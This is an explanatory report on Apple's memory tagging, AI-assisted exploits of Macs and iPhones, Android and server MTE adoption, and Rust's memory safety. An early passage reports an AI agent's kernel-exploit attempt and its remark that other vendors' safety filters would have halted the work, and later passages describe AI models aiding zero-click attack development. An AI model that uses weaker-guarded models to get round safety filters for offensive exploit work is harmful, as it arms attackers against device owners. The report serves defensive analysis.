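The agent's main obstacle was finding the address of an object it had placed in memory. The address changed with every restart, and the memory leak usually returned pages with nothing useful. The agent kept looking for a dependable method and was slow to accept one that might work about 1 time in 20. During one phase it went through about 70 restarts, which would probably have exposed an attack on a real victim's computer.

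The agent worked mainly in a virtual machine, a simulated Mac running on a physical M5 Max. It attributed some of its difficulty to this setup, because a quiet virtual machine leaves less useful data in memory than a busy physical Mac. On real hardware, the leak might have revealed the data the agent needed.

The virtual machine could also have made the attack easier. The agent's list of active defences includes KASLR, pointer authentication and protected kernel memory, but not memory tagging, and none of its reported failures came from a tag mismatch. The attempt therefore doesn't show whether Kimi K3's primitives would survive tag checks on a physical M5, which is what the challenge was mainly meant to test.

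According to the agent, the remaining work required luck or a better leak, but no new insight. That may be too optimistic. Three experts using Mythos Preview found the bugs and gained root access in about the time Kimi K3 spent failing to exploit bugs it had been given. But the two attempts used different models, people and machines, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

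Kimi K3 did have one practical advantage. According to the agent, the safety filters on an Anthropic or OpenAI model would have stopped the project as soon as it tried to analyse a kernel crash.

### The October iPhone jailbreak

A jailbreak removes Apple's restrictions on what an iPhone's owner can run. It needs much the same access as spyware, so jailbreaks give some indication of how hard the phone is to attack.

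Calif's *iPhone* (2026) contains four videos that the company showed on 16 October at Hexacon, a security conference in Paris. One shows a one-click attack through the messaging app Signal, and another shows an attack through Apple's iMessage. Calif said it would release everything "in due time" but gave no technical details.

MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* describes a jailbreak that only requires the victim to open a PDF received in a message. Shortly afterwards, app icons start moving around the screen. The phone stays compromised after a restart, without needing a computer to run the jailbreak again. Nobody had shown this kind of jailbreak on a current iPhone since iOS 9, released in 2015.

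The target was an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026). Such an attack has to escape an app's sandbox, take over the kernel and get past pointer authentication. Hexacon's organisers said the team had shown the jailbreak live on stage, and a recording by another researcher, Billy Ellis, showed a command line with root privileges. There is therefore evidence beyond Calif's own videos, although outsiders can't yet check how the exploit works.

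iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* describes the jailbreak as getting past Apple's memory protection. Calif's post doesn't mention MIE. Because MIE protects the kernel by default, an exploit that corrupted kernel memory on this phone would have had to deal with it. A logic flaw could have avoided it altogether, and without a technical report nobody outside the team can tell which part of MIE failed, if any did.

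WinFuture reports that Calif used AI models, including some from Anthropic, to help reverse-engineer Apple's software and find bugs. Calif did not identify the models. It told the German technology site Heise that human expertise was also important. This fits Calif's account of the Mac exploit, but doesn't show whether AI made the iPhone chain possible or only faster to build.

Apple had not commented by 18 October. Calif reported some of the bugs to Apple and planned to disclose the others. It said that iOS 27.2, which Apple released in late October, closed most of them. Before then, Calif showed that the jailbreak also worked, almost unchanged, on the new foldable iPhone Duo with iOS 27.1. It does not plan to release a public tool.

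### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting for people, such as journalists and politicians, who may be targets of sophisticated spyware. It blocks most types of message attachments and restricts web technologies and other features that attackers could use.

On 3 November, Calif posted a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro with the setting switched on. Rechsteiner (2026) describes the video in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*. The user accepts a malicious PDF over AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices, and Calif's animation soon appears on the screen. The user then installs iOS 27.2, but the animation returns when they enter the passcode. The attack began on an earlier version of iOS, and it was still unclear on 12 November whether it would work on a phone already running iOS 27.2.

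Adorno (2026) points out in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* that the user had to accept the file, so this was not a zero-click attack. By default, iPhones accept AirDrop files only from contacts. Users can allow files from strangers, but only for ten minutes at a time. An attacker would need to get past these limits or find another way to deliver the PDF.

The video came without an explanation, but Stefan Esser, a German researcher on Calif's team, later gave Heise some details, which Rechsteiner summarises. In Lockdown Mode, the phone opens PDFs from AirDrop or Safari in Apple's Preview app. Esser said that MIE is active in Preview only when Lockdown Mode is on, and that the team bypassed MIE there.

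Esser's account suggests that people who leave Lockdown Mode off don't get MIE's protection in Preview, even on a new iPhone. Attackers can look for other programs that Apple leaves unprotected by default. Extending the protection to Preview for everyone would make one route harder for attackers to use without requiring new hardware.

Brand expected tagging to be strongest against an attacker who can only send a file. If Calif got past tagging in Preview with only a PDF, that protection may be weaker than Brand expected. But the team could have used a bug that never causes a tag mismatch, which would show a gap in what tagging covers rather than a way to discover the tags.

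Esser said the attack still worked after the update because of a flaw in a part of the system that the update doesn't change. Apple had not fixed that flaw by 12 November because Calif had not yet sent it the technical details. Esser also said that the October jailbreak had worked in Lockdown Mode, although the videos didn't show this.

In March, Apple had said it knew of no successful attack by mercenary spyware on a device in Lockdown Mode. Calif's demonstration doesn't contradict that, because it was not a spyware attack on a real victim. Esser, who dismisses such statements as mainly marketing, thinks Lockdown Mode can turn off features, tighten other protections and force attackers to use a one-click attack instead of a zero-click one, but can't prevent attacks altogether.

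AI's role in the November exploit is even less clear. Calif combines AI with long experience when it looks for bugs. Rechsteiner also reports that the team is said to have access to an unreleased cyber model from OpenAI's Astra series, and that it said in a talk that the model could help build zero-click and one-click attacks within hours. There is no public evidence that Calif used this model for the Lockdown Mode attack.

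| | Calif, Mac | Kimi K3, Mac | Calif, iPhone (October) | Calif, iPhone (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | program already on the Mac | program already on the Mac | PDF opened from a message | PDF accepted over AirDrop |
| Result | root | kernel read and write, no root | root, even after a restart | control in Lockdown Mode, even after an update |
| AI's role | helped find the bugs and build the exploit | did the technical work | helped with reverse engineering and finding bugs | unknown |
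| MIE | on in the kernel | no evidence that tags were tested | bypassed, according to iTnews | bypassed in Preview, according to Esser |
| Fix | macOS 26.6 | macOS 26.6 | most bugs fixed in iOS 27.2 | one flaw still open on 12 November |

### Five days against five years

Calif got past MIE on a Mac in about five days, after Apple had spent five years developing it. This could mean that AI has already made Apple's most ambitious defence ineffective. It could also mean much less, because the exploit required experts and an unusually good pair of bugs, and it no longer works on an updated Mac.

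Comparing the two periods directly is misleading because Apple's work protects every new device against many bugs, including ones nobody has found yet, whereas Calif's exploit depended on two particular bugs. MIE could still be worthwhile if it made most other bugs useless to attackers.

There are signs that recent Apple hardware is much harder for other people to attack. ElcomSoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* reports that the company's tool for extracting data from iPhones works on devices with chips older than the A19 and M5, but fails on those two. ElcomSoft sells forensic software, so it has a commercial reason to get past the new protections. But ElcomSoft credits Apple's hardware protections in general and doesn't isolate the effect of MIE.

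Public jailbreaks are weaker evidence. The first for iOS 26 took 326 days to appear, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026). On iOS 26, the jailbreak supports only versions 26.0 and 26.0.1 on phones with A12 or A13 chips. The A14 to A18 chips also lack MIE, so MIE can't explain why the jailbreak doesn't support them.

The argument that Calif needed a rare pair of bugs has weakened since July. Blazakis and colleagues called the pair "especially, though not uniquely, powerful". By October the company had a much longer attack on a new iPhone, and in November it showed one that worked in Lockdown Mode. If suitable bugs were extremely rare, one small team would be unlikely to keep finding them.

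The cost model gives a rough idea of how unlikely this is. Suppose a team has 100 independent candidate bugs for each of two links in a chain. It can complete both links about 3% of the time if 1 in 500 candidates survives the defences, and about 75% of the time if 1 in 50 does. Calif had reported 38 bugs to Apple between March and late July, and the title of its Black Hat talk mentions "the ashes of 100 vulnerabilities". Neither number shows how many bugs Calif tried against MIE, but a survival rate as low as 1 in 500 is hard to reconcile with repeated success unless the team had far more candidates or was very good at choosing them.

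Calif similarly argues that MIE was never meant to stop every attack, and that as AI finds more bugs, some will inevitably be strong enough to get past it. This would happen even if MIE kept blocking the same share of bugs. Apple can respond by fixing bugs faster, protecting more programs or closing off techniques that several exploits share. Calif expected Apple to fix both the two bugs used on the Mac and the "attack path", and fixing the path could make some future bugs less useful.

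So far, the successes have come from one company with experienced researchers and access to some of the strongest AI models. That is more reassuring for people worried about ordinary criminals than for likely targets of commercial spyware, because a spyware company that already spends millions of dollars on an exploit chain can afford three specialists for a week. But such a company may not have had access to Mythos Preview in the spring, and Kimi K3's failure suggests that a freely available model was not yet an adequate replacement.

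## Memory tagging on Android phones and servers: cost and default settings

Android phones with memory-tagging hardware went on sale two years before the iPhone 17. As of December 2026, Google's own version of Android still uses that hardware only when the owner turns on a special protection setting, and then only in a small part of the system (Keverenge, 2026, *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support*).

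### From a 2018 specification to an opt-in setting

Arm added MTE to its processor architecture in 2018, according to *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne® Processors* (Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues, 2025). Arm published a white paper about MTE in 2019, and in August of that year Google announced that it was working with Arm on the feature. Arm first tested MTE on a development board in 2022. The Pixel 8 made it available to the public in October 2023.

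Android's software supported memory tagging before phones did. Android Open Source Project's *Arm Memory Tagging Extension* lists the parts of Android 12 built to use tagging, including most networking services, Bluetooth and the central system server. Google chose processes that have special privileges, handle untrusted data and can run with tagging without a noticeable delay. But Pixels have tagging off by default, so these choices have no effect for most owners. A developer can restart the phone with tagging on, although Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* calls this configuration experimental and warns that it may make the phone slower or less stable.

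The kernel's default settings are better suited to finding bugs than to stopping attacks. With tagging on, the kernel reports the first mismatch and then stops checking tags, so an attacker who triggered one report would face no further tag checks.

Android 16 made memory tagging (MTE) easier to turn on in 2025. Google's *Advanced Protection* (2025) introduced a single switch for journalists, elected officials and other people at risk of targeted attacks. The switch also turns on MTE for supported apps on phones with suitable processors, according to the news site Android Authority.

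Google has said little about why tagging is still off for everyone else. Its platform documentation says it plans to add more components as it learns how future hardware performs, which suggests speed is the main concern. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes several new Advanced Protection features but does not mention MTE. It also says organisations will be able to turn on Advanced Protection on phones they manage, which could bring tagging to employees who would not have found the setting themselves.

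### Why app makers rarely opt in

App developers can request tagging with one line in an app's settings file, but few do. Neither Apple nor Google encourages it, according to GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android.

App developers also have little incentive to turn tagging on. When tagging finds a mismatch, the app crashes, so users notice a bug that had caused no visible trouble for years and blame the developer. The benefit appears only if someone attacks the app, and most users gain nothing because their phones lack MTE.

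Some apps need more than a one-line change. As on the iPhone, developers have to adapt any custom memory allocator themselves. To tag the stack, where functions keep their local variables, they have to build a separate version of the app that runs only on phones with MTE.

Google could reverse the default without waiting for developers. Brand found a system setting on the Pixel 8 that turns tagging on for every app that doesn't opt out. Apps with memory bugs would then crash until their developers fixed the bugs or opted out. The crashes would annoy users in the short term but also reveal many bugs.

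### GrapheneOS and hardened_malloc

GrapheneOS turned on memory tagging across its system in October 2023, the month the Pixel 8 came out. By August 2026, tagging covered the kernel and every standard process of the base system, except for a few device-specific processes.

Most of the tagging happens in the project's own allocator, hardened_malloc. *Exploring GrapheneOS secure allocator* (Stefanski, 2025) examines it on a Pixel 9a. The allocator sorts requests of less than 128 kilobytes into 49 size classes and gives each class its own 32-gigabyte range of addresses. Within a class, it picks a free slot at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to place one object beside another. It also delays the reuse of freed slots, which for the smallest objects pass through two waiting lists of 8,192 slots each.

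When a program frees an object, the allocator sets the slot's tag to 0, which it never gives to a small object in use. Any access through a stale pointer therefore fails until a new object fills the slot. As in Apple's allocator, the new object gets a random tag that differs from the neighbours' tags and the slot's previous one.

When a program frees memory, Apple's allocator immediately retags only the smaller blocks, but it separates objects by type, whereas hardened_malloc separates them only by size. An attacker on GrapheneOS can therefore still try to fill a freed slot with a different type of object of the same size, and only the tags and the delay before the slot is reused guard against this.

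Standard Android starts each app as a copy of one parent process, so all apps have much the same memory layout, and an address leaked from one can help an attacker against another. GrapheneOS starts each app with a fresh layout, which makes apps launch more slowly and use more memory.

Even GrapheneOS leaves tagging off by default for most apps that users install, because some would crash. Users can turn it on for all of them and exempt the ones that fail, which the project says are uncommon. Three years of use show that a Pixel can run almost its whole operating system with tagging on. But people who install GrapheneOS have chosen security over convenience, so Google's other customers may tolerate fewer crashes than they do.

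### The missing feature on the Pixel 11

The Pixel 11 went on sale on 20 August 2026. GrapheneOS had a partial version running within about a week, but found no support for MTE in the phone's software or firmware and was nearly certain the hardware lacked it too. "It appears Google cut an important security feature to save money," the project wrote. It advised people not to buy the phone and said it might skip the whole series, as Simons (2026) reported in *There's no GrapheneOS for Pixel 11 phones*.

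The advice about hardware proved premature. In early September, GrapheneOS examined a test version of Android 17 QPR2, Google's next quarterly update, and found signs that the processor did support MTE. The project now suspected that Google had removed most of the circuitry that speeds up tag checks in the processor's cache (Keverenge, 2026, *The Pixel 11 may not be a lost cause for GrapheneOS*). That would explain why the firmware left MTE off.

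GrapheneOS bypassed the block and measured a slowdown of only about 5% in limited tests, using the mode that checks reads immediately and writes later. *Pixel 11 、アプデでMTE有効化！GrapheneOS対応に道* (すまほん!!, 2026) reports that the team then worried about a processor fault that might make tagging unreliable, but Google's engineers gave the team no information.

Google released QPR2 for Pixels on 10 November, and GrapheneOS confirmed the next day that memory tagging worked. *GrapheneOS for Pixel 11 is almost here* (Simons, 2026) reports that GrapheneOS described the overhead as similar to that on earlier Pixels. GrapheneOS also withdrew its theory about the cache, which it had based on leaks about designs that Google did not use. By 3 December, it had not announced a release date for its Pixel 11 version.

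Google had not explained the gap by mid-November. *Conditions for GrapheneOS support on the Pixel 11* (2026) found no mention of MTE in Google's launch announcement or in the developer release notes for QPR2, so nearly everything public about it comes from GrapheneOS. If its account is right, the Pixel 11 was on sale for almost 12 weeks without working MTE, and Advanced Protection could not have provided tagging during that time. Few owners would have noticed, because MTE is off by default and losing it changes nothing most people see.

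### What tagging costs on a phone

Noh and colleagues measured MTE's overhead on the Pixel 8 and 9 with 12 standard test programs. Each phone has three kinds of processor core, and the overhead depends heavily on which kind runs the program and how strictly it checks tags.

| Processor core and mode | Average running time with tagging | Worst of the 12 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8 performance core, synchronous | 1.56× | 6.64× |
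| Pixel 8 performance core, asymmetric | 1.10× | 1.29× |
| Pixel 8 big core, synchronous | 1.23× | 1.83× |
| Pixel 8 big core, asymmetric | 1.17× | 1.81× |
| Pixel 8 little core, synchronous | 1.14× | 1.32× |
| AmpereOne server core, synchronous | 1.10× | 1.43× |

Asymmetric mode is the compromise that GrapheneOS tested on the Pixel 11.

The 6.64× result comes from hmmer, a program that searches protein sequences. It spends much of its time in a short loop that writes to memory repeatedly. In synchronous mode, the Pixel's performance core doesn't begin a second write to tagged memory until it has checked the tag for the first, so the writes can't overlap.

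To test this explanation, the researchers wrote a tiny program that did little except write to one address. Tagging made it 7.4 times slower. With tagging off, they inserted an instruction that forces each write to wait for the previous one, which made the program 6.2 times slower. With both the instruction and tagging on, the program was no slower than with tagging alone. The waiting therefore accounts for nearly all of the slowdown.

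The same program, hmmer, ran only 1% slower on the Pixel's big core, so the slowdown comes from one processor design rather than from tagging itself. But a compiler took nearly twice as long to run on the big core, even in the modes meant to be fast, apparently because the core runs out of room to track unfinished tag checks when a program mixes scattered and sequential reads over a large amount of data.

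A slowdown as large as hmmer's occurs only when a particularly susceptible loop runs on a particularly susceptible core in the strictest mode. On the same core in the same mode, four of the 12 programs slowed by less than 10%. Excluding hmmer lowers that core's average from 1.56× to about 1.36×. Phone apps also spend much of their time waiting for the user or the network, while these test programs keep the processor busy throughout.

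Even so, 1.36× is a large slowdown to impose on every phone owner. The strict mode that Apple considers essential has high overhead on the Pixel's fastest core, and the mode with less overhead gives weaker protection against bad writes. Google can't copy Apple's default on the Pixel 8 or 9 without accepting a substantial slowdown in demanding programs or changing how it applies tagging.

Better chips reduce this conflict, as the 2% average on Apple's M5 shows. Allocators can also help by leaving large blocks untagged. One compiler test slowed by 29% on the M5 because tagging large blocks takes time. When Noh and colleagues tagged only blocks smaller than 32 kilobytes, the slowdown fell to 8%. Apple and GrapheneOS both leave their largest blocks untagged.

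### Tagging on servers

Ampere launched AmpereOne, the first data-centre processor with MTE, in 2024, and it supports only synchronous mode. Processors normally pass a value they have just written straight to an instruction that needs it, without waiting for memory. On AmpereOne, tags sometimes interfere with this shortcut. That interference, a different cause from the one behind the earlier hmmer result, produced AmpereOne's worst result in the table, also from hmmer. Ampere confirmed the fault and said it had fixed the problem in the next generation.

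Noh and colleagues also tested four common server programs. The databases RocksDB and PostgreSQL and the web server Nginx usually slowed by less than 18%. Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory, slowed by up to 40%, even when it didn't use tagging itself. They traced this to the Linux kernel, which caused the processor to check tags on the kernel's own untagged memory. After they changed the kernel, Memcached slowed by less than 5% and the other programs by less than 13%. When requests came from a separate machine, as they usually do in practice, they found no significant slowdown for Memcached or Nginx.

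Memory is a bigger concern in a data centre than on a phone. Arm's standard design reserves 3% of memory for tags, which is roughly 30 gigabytes on a server with a terabyte. Kaushik and colleagues explain that AmpereOne avoids this by storing tags in spare bits that servers already have for correcting memory errors. Their paper is Ampere's own account of its product, and one of its authors also worked on the study by Noh and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

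The benefit of tagging depends on the kinds of bugs attackers find. Kaushik and colleagues cite a Microsoft analysis in which tagging would reliably stop the roughly 13% of reported bugs that overflow directly into the next object. Another 53% were use-after-free bugs or accesses that land farther away, where an attacker who guesses blindly succeeds about 6% of the time. If attackers used bugs in these proportions and needed one guess for each, tagging would stop about 63% of first attempts. That looks worthwhile for a server that already tolerates a few per cent of overhead.

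But a cloud provider can't make that trade for its customers as easily as Apple can for iPhone owners, because each customer runs their own operating system and decides whether to use tagging in it. Also, most servers use x86 processors, whose makers announced a comparable feature, ChkTag, only in late 2025.

### How many phones have tagging on by default

Almost all phones that run their maker's own software and have tagging on by default are iPhone 17 or later models. A rough estimate of their share assumes that people use about 5 billion smartphones, that Apple sells 240 million iPhones a year, and that two-thirds of those sold since September 2025 have the new chips. These are round numbers rather than reported sales. Over 15 months, that comes to 200 million phones, or 4% of those in use.

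The true share could easily be half or twice this estimate. It would be under 2% if 100 million of 6 billion phones were protected, and 7.5% if 300 million of 4 billion were. GrapheneOS has too few users to affect the estimate.

If every phone sold from today has tagging on and a share *r* of phones, chosen at random, is replaced each year, coverage after *t* years is 1 − 0.96 × (1 − *r*)ᵗ. Coverage rises faster if people replace the oldest phones first.

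| Phones replaced each year | Years to 90% coverage, replacement at random | Years to 90% coverage, oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 4 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |

The true figure should fall between the last two columns, because people rarely discard a new phone but often pass on an old one. At a replacement rate of 1 in 4, 90% coverage would take between 3.5 and 8 years. AI models change much faster. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 got past ordinary defences far more often than a version of GPT-5.4 from seven weeks earlier.

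The table is also optimistic, since most new phones don't have tagging on. If Apple is the only company that keeps it on by default, coverage will level off at the iPhone's share of phones in use. With the sales assumed above and 1 in 4 phones replaced each year, that share is about a fifth, or somewhat more if iPhones last longer than other phones.

Google could protect existing Pixels with a software update, but even 40 million of them would add less than one percentage point, so other Android makers matter more. Noh and colleagues note that Samsung's Galaxy S23 has almost the same cores as the Pixel 8. Android Authority found text in a Samsung app suggesting that the company was preparing an MTE switch, with a warning that tagging could slow the phone down. GrapheneOS says that Motorola's Signature 27 meets its requirements using Qualcomm's version of MTE, so the hardware is spreading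 beyond Pixels. Most of those phones would still be unprotected if users had to find the switch and turn it on themselves.

People who expect to be targeted can get memory tagging now by buying a recent iPhone, using GrapheneOS on a supported Pixel or turning on Android's Advanced Protection, though Advanced Protection leaves most of Android untagged. Billions of phones still have no tagging, so an attacker who will accept any victim can target those instead.

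## Rust in Android, the Linux kernel and browsers

Rust, a programming language that grew out of the browser maker Mozilla, has a compiler that checks for memory-safety bugs before a program ships. Its protection therefore reaches every device that gets the update, including phones without tagging hardware.

### Ownership and borrowing

Every value in a Rust program has one owner, usually a variable or a larger object that contains it. The program frees the value when the owner goes away, so programmers don't free memory by hand and can't free it twice by mistake. Other code can borrow the value by taking a reference to it. The compiler's borrow checker works out how long each reference stays in use and rejects the program if a reference could outlive the value (Owen, 2026, *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*).

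In the earlier use-after-free example, two parts of a browser had pointers to the same tab. In Rust, one part would own the tab and the other could only borrow it. The compiler would reject code in which the borrowed reference might outlast the tab. If both parts need to keep the tab in memory, the programmer can use a reference-counted pointer, which frees the tab once neither part holds a pointer to it.

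Rust also lets a value have either any number of read-only references or one reference that can change it, but not both at once. This prevents a less obvious kind of use-after-free. When a list outgrows its memory, it has to move to a larger block, and any reference to an item in the old block would then point at freed memory. The compiler therefore rejects code that adds to a list while a reference to one of its items is still in use. The same rule prevents data races, in which two threads use the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it.

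The compiler can't know the length of the name a stranger will send to a chat program, so Rust checks for overflows while the program runs. If the program tried to copy a 24-byte name into a 16-byte buffer, it would panic, which usually means stopping with an error. An attacker could still crash the program this way but couldn't overwrite the function address next to the buffer.

Safe Rust also prevents a program from reading memory it hasn't filled in or treating one type of object as another. Calif's Mac exploit used one bug of each kind, and memory tagging is weak against both. In the code it covers, Rust blocks more kinds of bug outright than tagging does.

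### What unsafe blocks leave to the programmer

Rust's compiler can't check everything an operating system has to do, such as controlling hardware or calling C functions. Programmers put these operations in blocks marked `unsafe`. Inside a block, they can follow raw pointers, which the borrow checker doesn't track, and call functions that are safe only under conditions the compiler can't verify. Most of Rust's other checks still apply.

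The programmer must ensure that an unsafe block is sound, meaning that no safe code can use it to cause undefined behaviour. Undefined behaviour is anything for which the language provides no guarantees, such as reading freed memory. Programmers usually wrap an unsafe block in a safe function that checks its inputs, so a reviewer can focus on a small amount of code. But if that code contains a mistake, safe code elsewhere can corrupt memory just by calling the function.

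Kobzol (2026) warns in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that this convention makes it misleading to compare the number of vulnerabilities reported in Rust and C. A Rust library can receive a CVE, an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, because a safe program could misuse it, even if no real program does. Many C functions also corrupt memory when a program misuses them, but C programmers generally treat that as a bug in the program.

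### Android's vulnerability figures

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), Google's account of its progress, reports that memory-safety bugs made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. The share was above 70%, a typical level for the industry, from 2019 to 2021 and has been below 70% since. The number of memory-safety bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other kinds of bug became more common.

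Rust can't explain the whole decline in the share of Android vulnerabilities that are memory-safety bugs. Google's engineers added very little Rust before 2023, and the share had already dropped below 70% by then. Android also contains a lot of Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe but less suited to low-level work. By 2025, Google was adding slightly more Rust than C++ to its own Android code, after subtracting deleted lines.

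The figures cover Google's code and open-source code in the Android platform, so they appear to leave out proprietary components such as the Dolby decoder that Project Zero used to attack the Pixel 9.

The difference in bug density is much larger. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. Google describes this as a reduction of more than 1,000 times, although the ratio of the two figures is about 5,000.

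One bug is a very small sample. If such bugs turn up at random, finding one is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an underlying average of up to about 5.6 in the same amount of code. That would be 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. A bigger problem for the comparison is that people have spent many more years looking for bugs in Android's C and C++ code.

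About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as buggy as C, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe Rust is less buggy than C because most of Rust's checks still apply, reviewers look at it more carefully and programmers can reason about each block separately.

Rust also seems to save Google time. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google reversed medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and teams may choose Rust for newer, cleaner parts of the system. But if the savings are real, even companies that don't care much about security have a reason to adopt Rust. Few app developers have a similar reason to turn on memory tagging.

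### The Rust bug that Scudo blocked

The one potential vulnerability was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes AVIF images. A mistake involving unsafe code let it write past the end of a buffer. Google fixed the bug before any public release and gave it a CVE number so that engineers would prioritize the fix.

Even without the fix, attackers could not have exploited the bug on a phone using Scudo. Scudo puts guard pages around large allocations, and the overflow ran into one of them, crashing the program before any other memory was corrupted. The crash also helped Google's engineers find the bug, but they took longer because the crash report didn't clearly show that an overflow was the cause. They have since improved the reports.

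The protection depended on the size of the buffer, because Scudo doesn't put a guard page between small neighbouring allocations. A similar bug in a smaller buffer might have been exploitable. The protection also depended on the phone, because some manufacturers don't use Scudo. Google is working with them to make it mandatory.

### Why old code gets safer

Android still contains a lot of old C and C++, and Google has not tried to rewrite it all. Google's strategy relies on the idea that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Developers gradually find and fix the bugs in old code, so if they write new code in a memory-safe language, the number of vulnerabilities falls even though the old code remains.

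The decline works like radioactive decay. Suppose a system has 1,000 hidden flaws, each equally likely to be found in any given year. If the half-life is *h* years, the number still hidden after *t* years is 1,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). A three-year half-life leaves 500 after three years, while a one-year half-life leaves 125.

New code can cancel this progress by introducing more flaws. If flaws have a three-year half-life, adding about 231 a year would keep the total at 1,000. The table shows how many hidden flaws would remain after three years with and without those additions.

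| | Three-year half-life | One-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| New code adds 231 flaws a year | 1,000 | 417 |
| New code adds none | 500 | 125 |

In this example, faster searching helps more than safe new code over three years, and the two together help most. Over a longer period, safe new code matters more, because with unsafe new code and a one-year half-life, the total would never fall below about 333.

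The weak point is the assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find. People find the easy ones first, so the half-life gets longer as code ages, and old code can seem clean because the usual methods no longer find anything. A new method may then reveal old bugs, such as the 17-year-old FreeBSD bug that Mythos Preview found. Google's falling numbers reflect fewer memory-safety bugs being found by its engineers and outside researchers, but they don't measure how many a better searcher could still find.

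### Who shortens the half-life

AI search helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. Whether this improves security depends on who finds each flaw first, because a defender will usually fix it and an attacker will keep it secret.

Suppose attackers do a tenth of the searching at first and no new flaws appear. The next table shows what happens over three years if AI cuts the overall half-life from three years to one, depending on which side causes the change.

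| Who searches faster | Flaws still hidden | Flaws attackers find first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 | 50 |
| Both sides, equally | 125 | 88 |
| Only defenders | 125 | 29 |
| Only attackers | 125 | 613 |

The same half-life can therefore be good or very bad for users. Even if both sides speed up equally, attackers find more flaws in the first three years, although their eventual total stays at 100. Defenders do better only if they do a larger share of the searching.

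Defenders have some advantages, such as being able to scan code before releasing it and having the source code of proprietary programs, but they also have to fix the bugs they find. Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI scanning system, code-named MDASH, to look for bugs in the Linux kernel. It sent 59 reports to the kernel's developers, who had merged 38 fixes by 11 November (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). If each report needs one fix, about a third were still waiting for one. The lab also demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary local user full control, so at least some of these bugs would have been valuable to an attacker.

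Until a merged fix reaches users' devices, it can also help attackers, as it did with Firefox and Discord.

### Rust in the Linux kernel

Linux first accepted Rust in version 6.1, as an experiment to see whether the language was worth the trouble. The kernel's senior developers ended the experiment at their December 2025 summit, and Miguel Ojeda (2025), who leads the Rust for Linux project, submitted a patch to remove the official warnings that Rust was experimental. DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code* (2025) quotes him as writing, "Rust is here to stay." The change took effect in Linux 7.0, released in April 2026, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Kernel 7.0 Is a Bit More Rusty* (2026).

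Nearly all of the Linux kernel is still C. In April 2025 it had about 34 million lines of C and 25,000 of Rust, according to an article quoted in Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'*. Rust was less than 0.1% of the kernel. In February 2026, a post in *Lines by C vs Rust*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, said that the amount of Rust had more than quadrupled in a year. Four times 25,000 lines would still be only about 0.3% of the kernel.

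Lines of code are a poor measure of how much an attacker can reach, though. Most of the kernel's code supports hardware that a given device doesn't have, while some small components are available to almost every program. One of these is Binder, which passes messages between parts of Android and now has a Rust version. *Lines by C vs Rust* (Ojeda, 2026) describes Binder as critical to the security, speed and basic operation of the systems that use it.

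Kernel developers use Rust mainly for new drivers, which fits the decay argument. Drivers are also where Android seems weakest. DevClass reports that in December 2025 the graphics subsystem's developers expected to require Rust for new drivers in about a year. Core code that every version of the kernel must include is harder to write in Rust, because Rust's tools don't yet support every type of processor that Linux runs on.

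The kernel's first Rust CVE came in the same month as the summit. It was a data race in the Rust version of Binder, in which two threads could change the same list at once. Safe Rust prevents data races, so the mistake had to involve unsafe code. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* explains that an attacker could crash the system but not take it over, and Red Hat's *Bug 2422751 (CVE-2025-68260)* (2025) rates the severity as medium.

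Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who posts as gregkh (2025), pointed out that on the day of the first Rust CVE, the kernel team issued 159 other CVEs, all for C code. These counts are a poor measure of bug density because the kernel has about 34 million lines of C and perhaps 100,000 of Rust. That day's CVEs work out to roughly 5 per million lines of C and 10 per million lines of Rust. The higher rate for Rust isn't evidence against it either, because the day drew attention only because it had the first Rust CVE. The kernel doesn't yet have enough Rust for a useful comparison.

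### Chrome, Firefox and Windows

Vander Stoep reports that Chrome's developers have replaced its PNG, JSON and web font parsers with Rust versions. These parsers are good candidates because they process untrusted data. Under Chromium's Rule of 2 guideline, code should have no more than two of three risky properties: handling untrusted data, using a memory-unsafe language and running without a sandbox. Because Rust is memory-safe, Chrome can run these parsers in a more privileged process without breaking the rule.

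Most of the rest of Chrome is C++, including V8, where both AI-assisted chains against current Chrome began. Rewriting V8 in Rust would help only partly, because V8 turns JavaScript into machine code while a page is running, and Rust's compiler doesn't check that machine code. In Calif's first V8 bug, the Maglev compiler produced code that left out a step the garbage collector relied on. A version of Maglev written in safe Rust could have had the same bug. The heap sandbox is useful partly because it can contain this kind of error.

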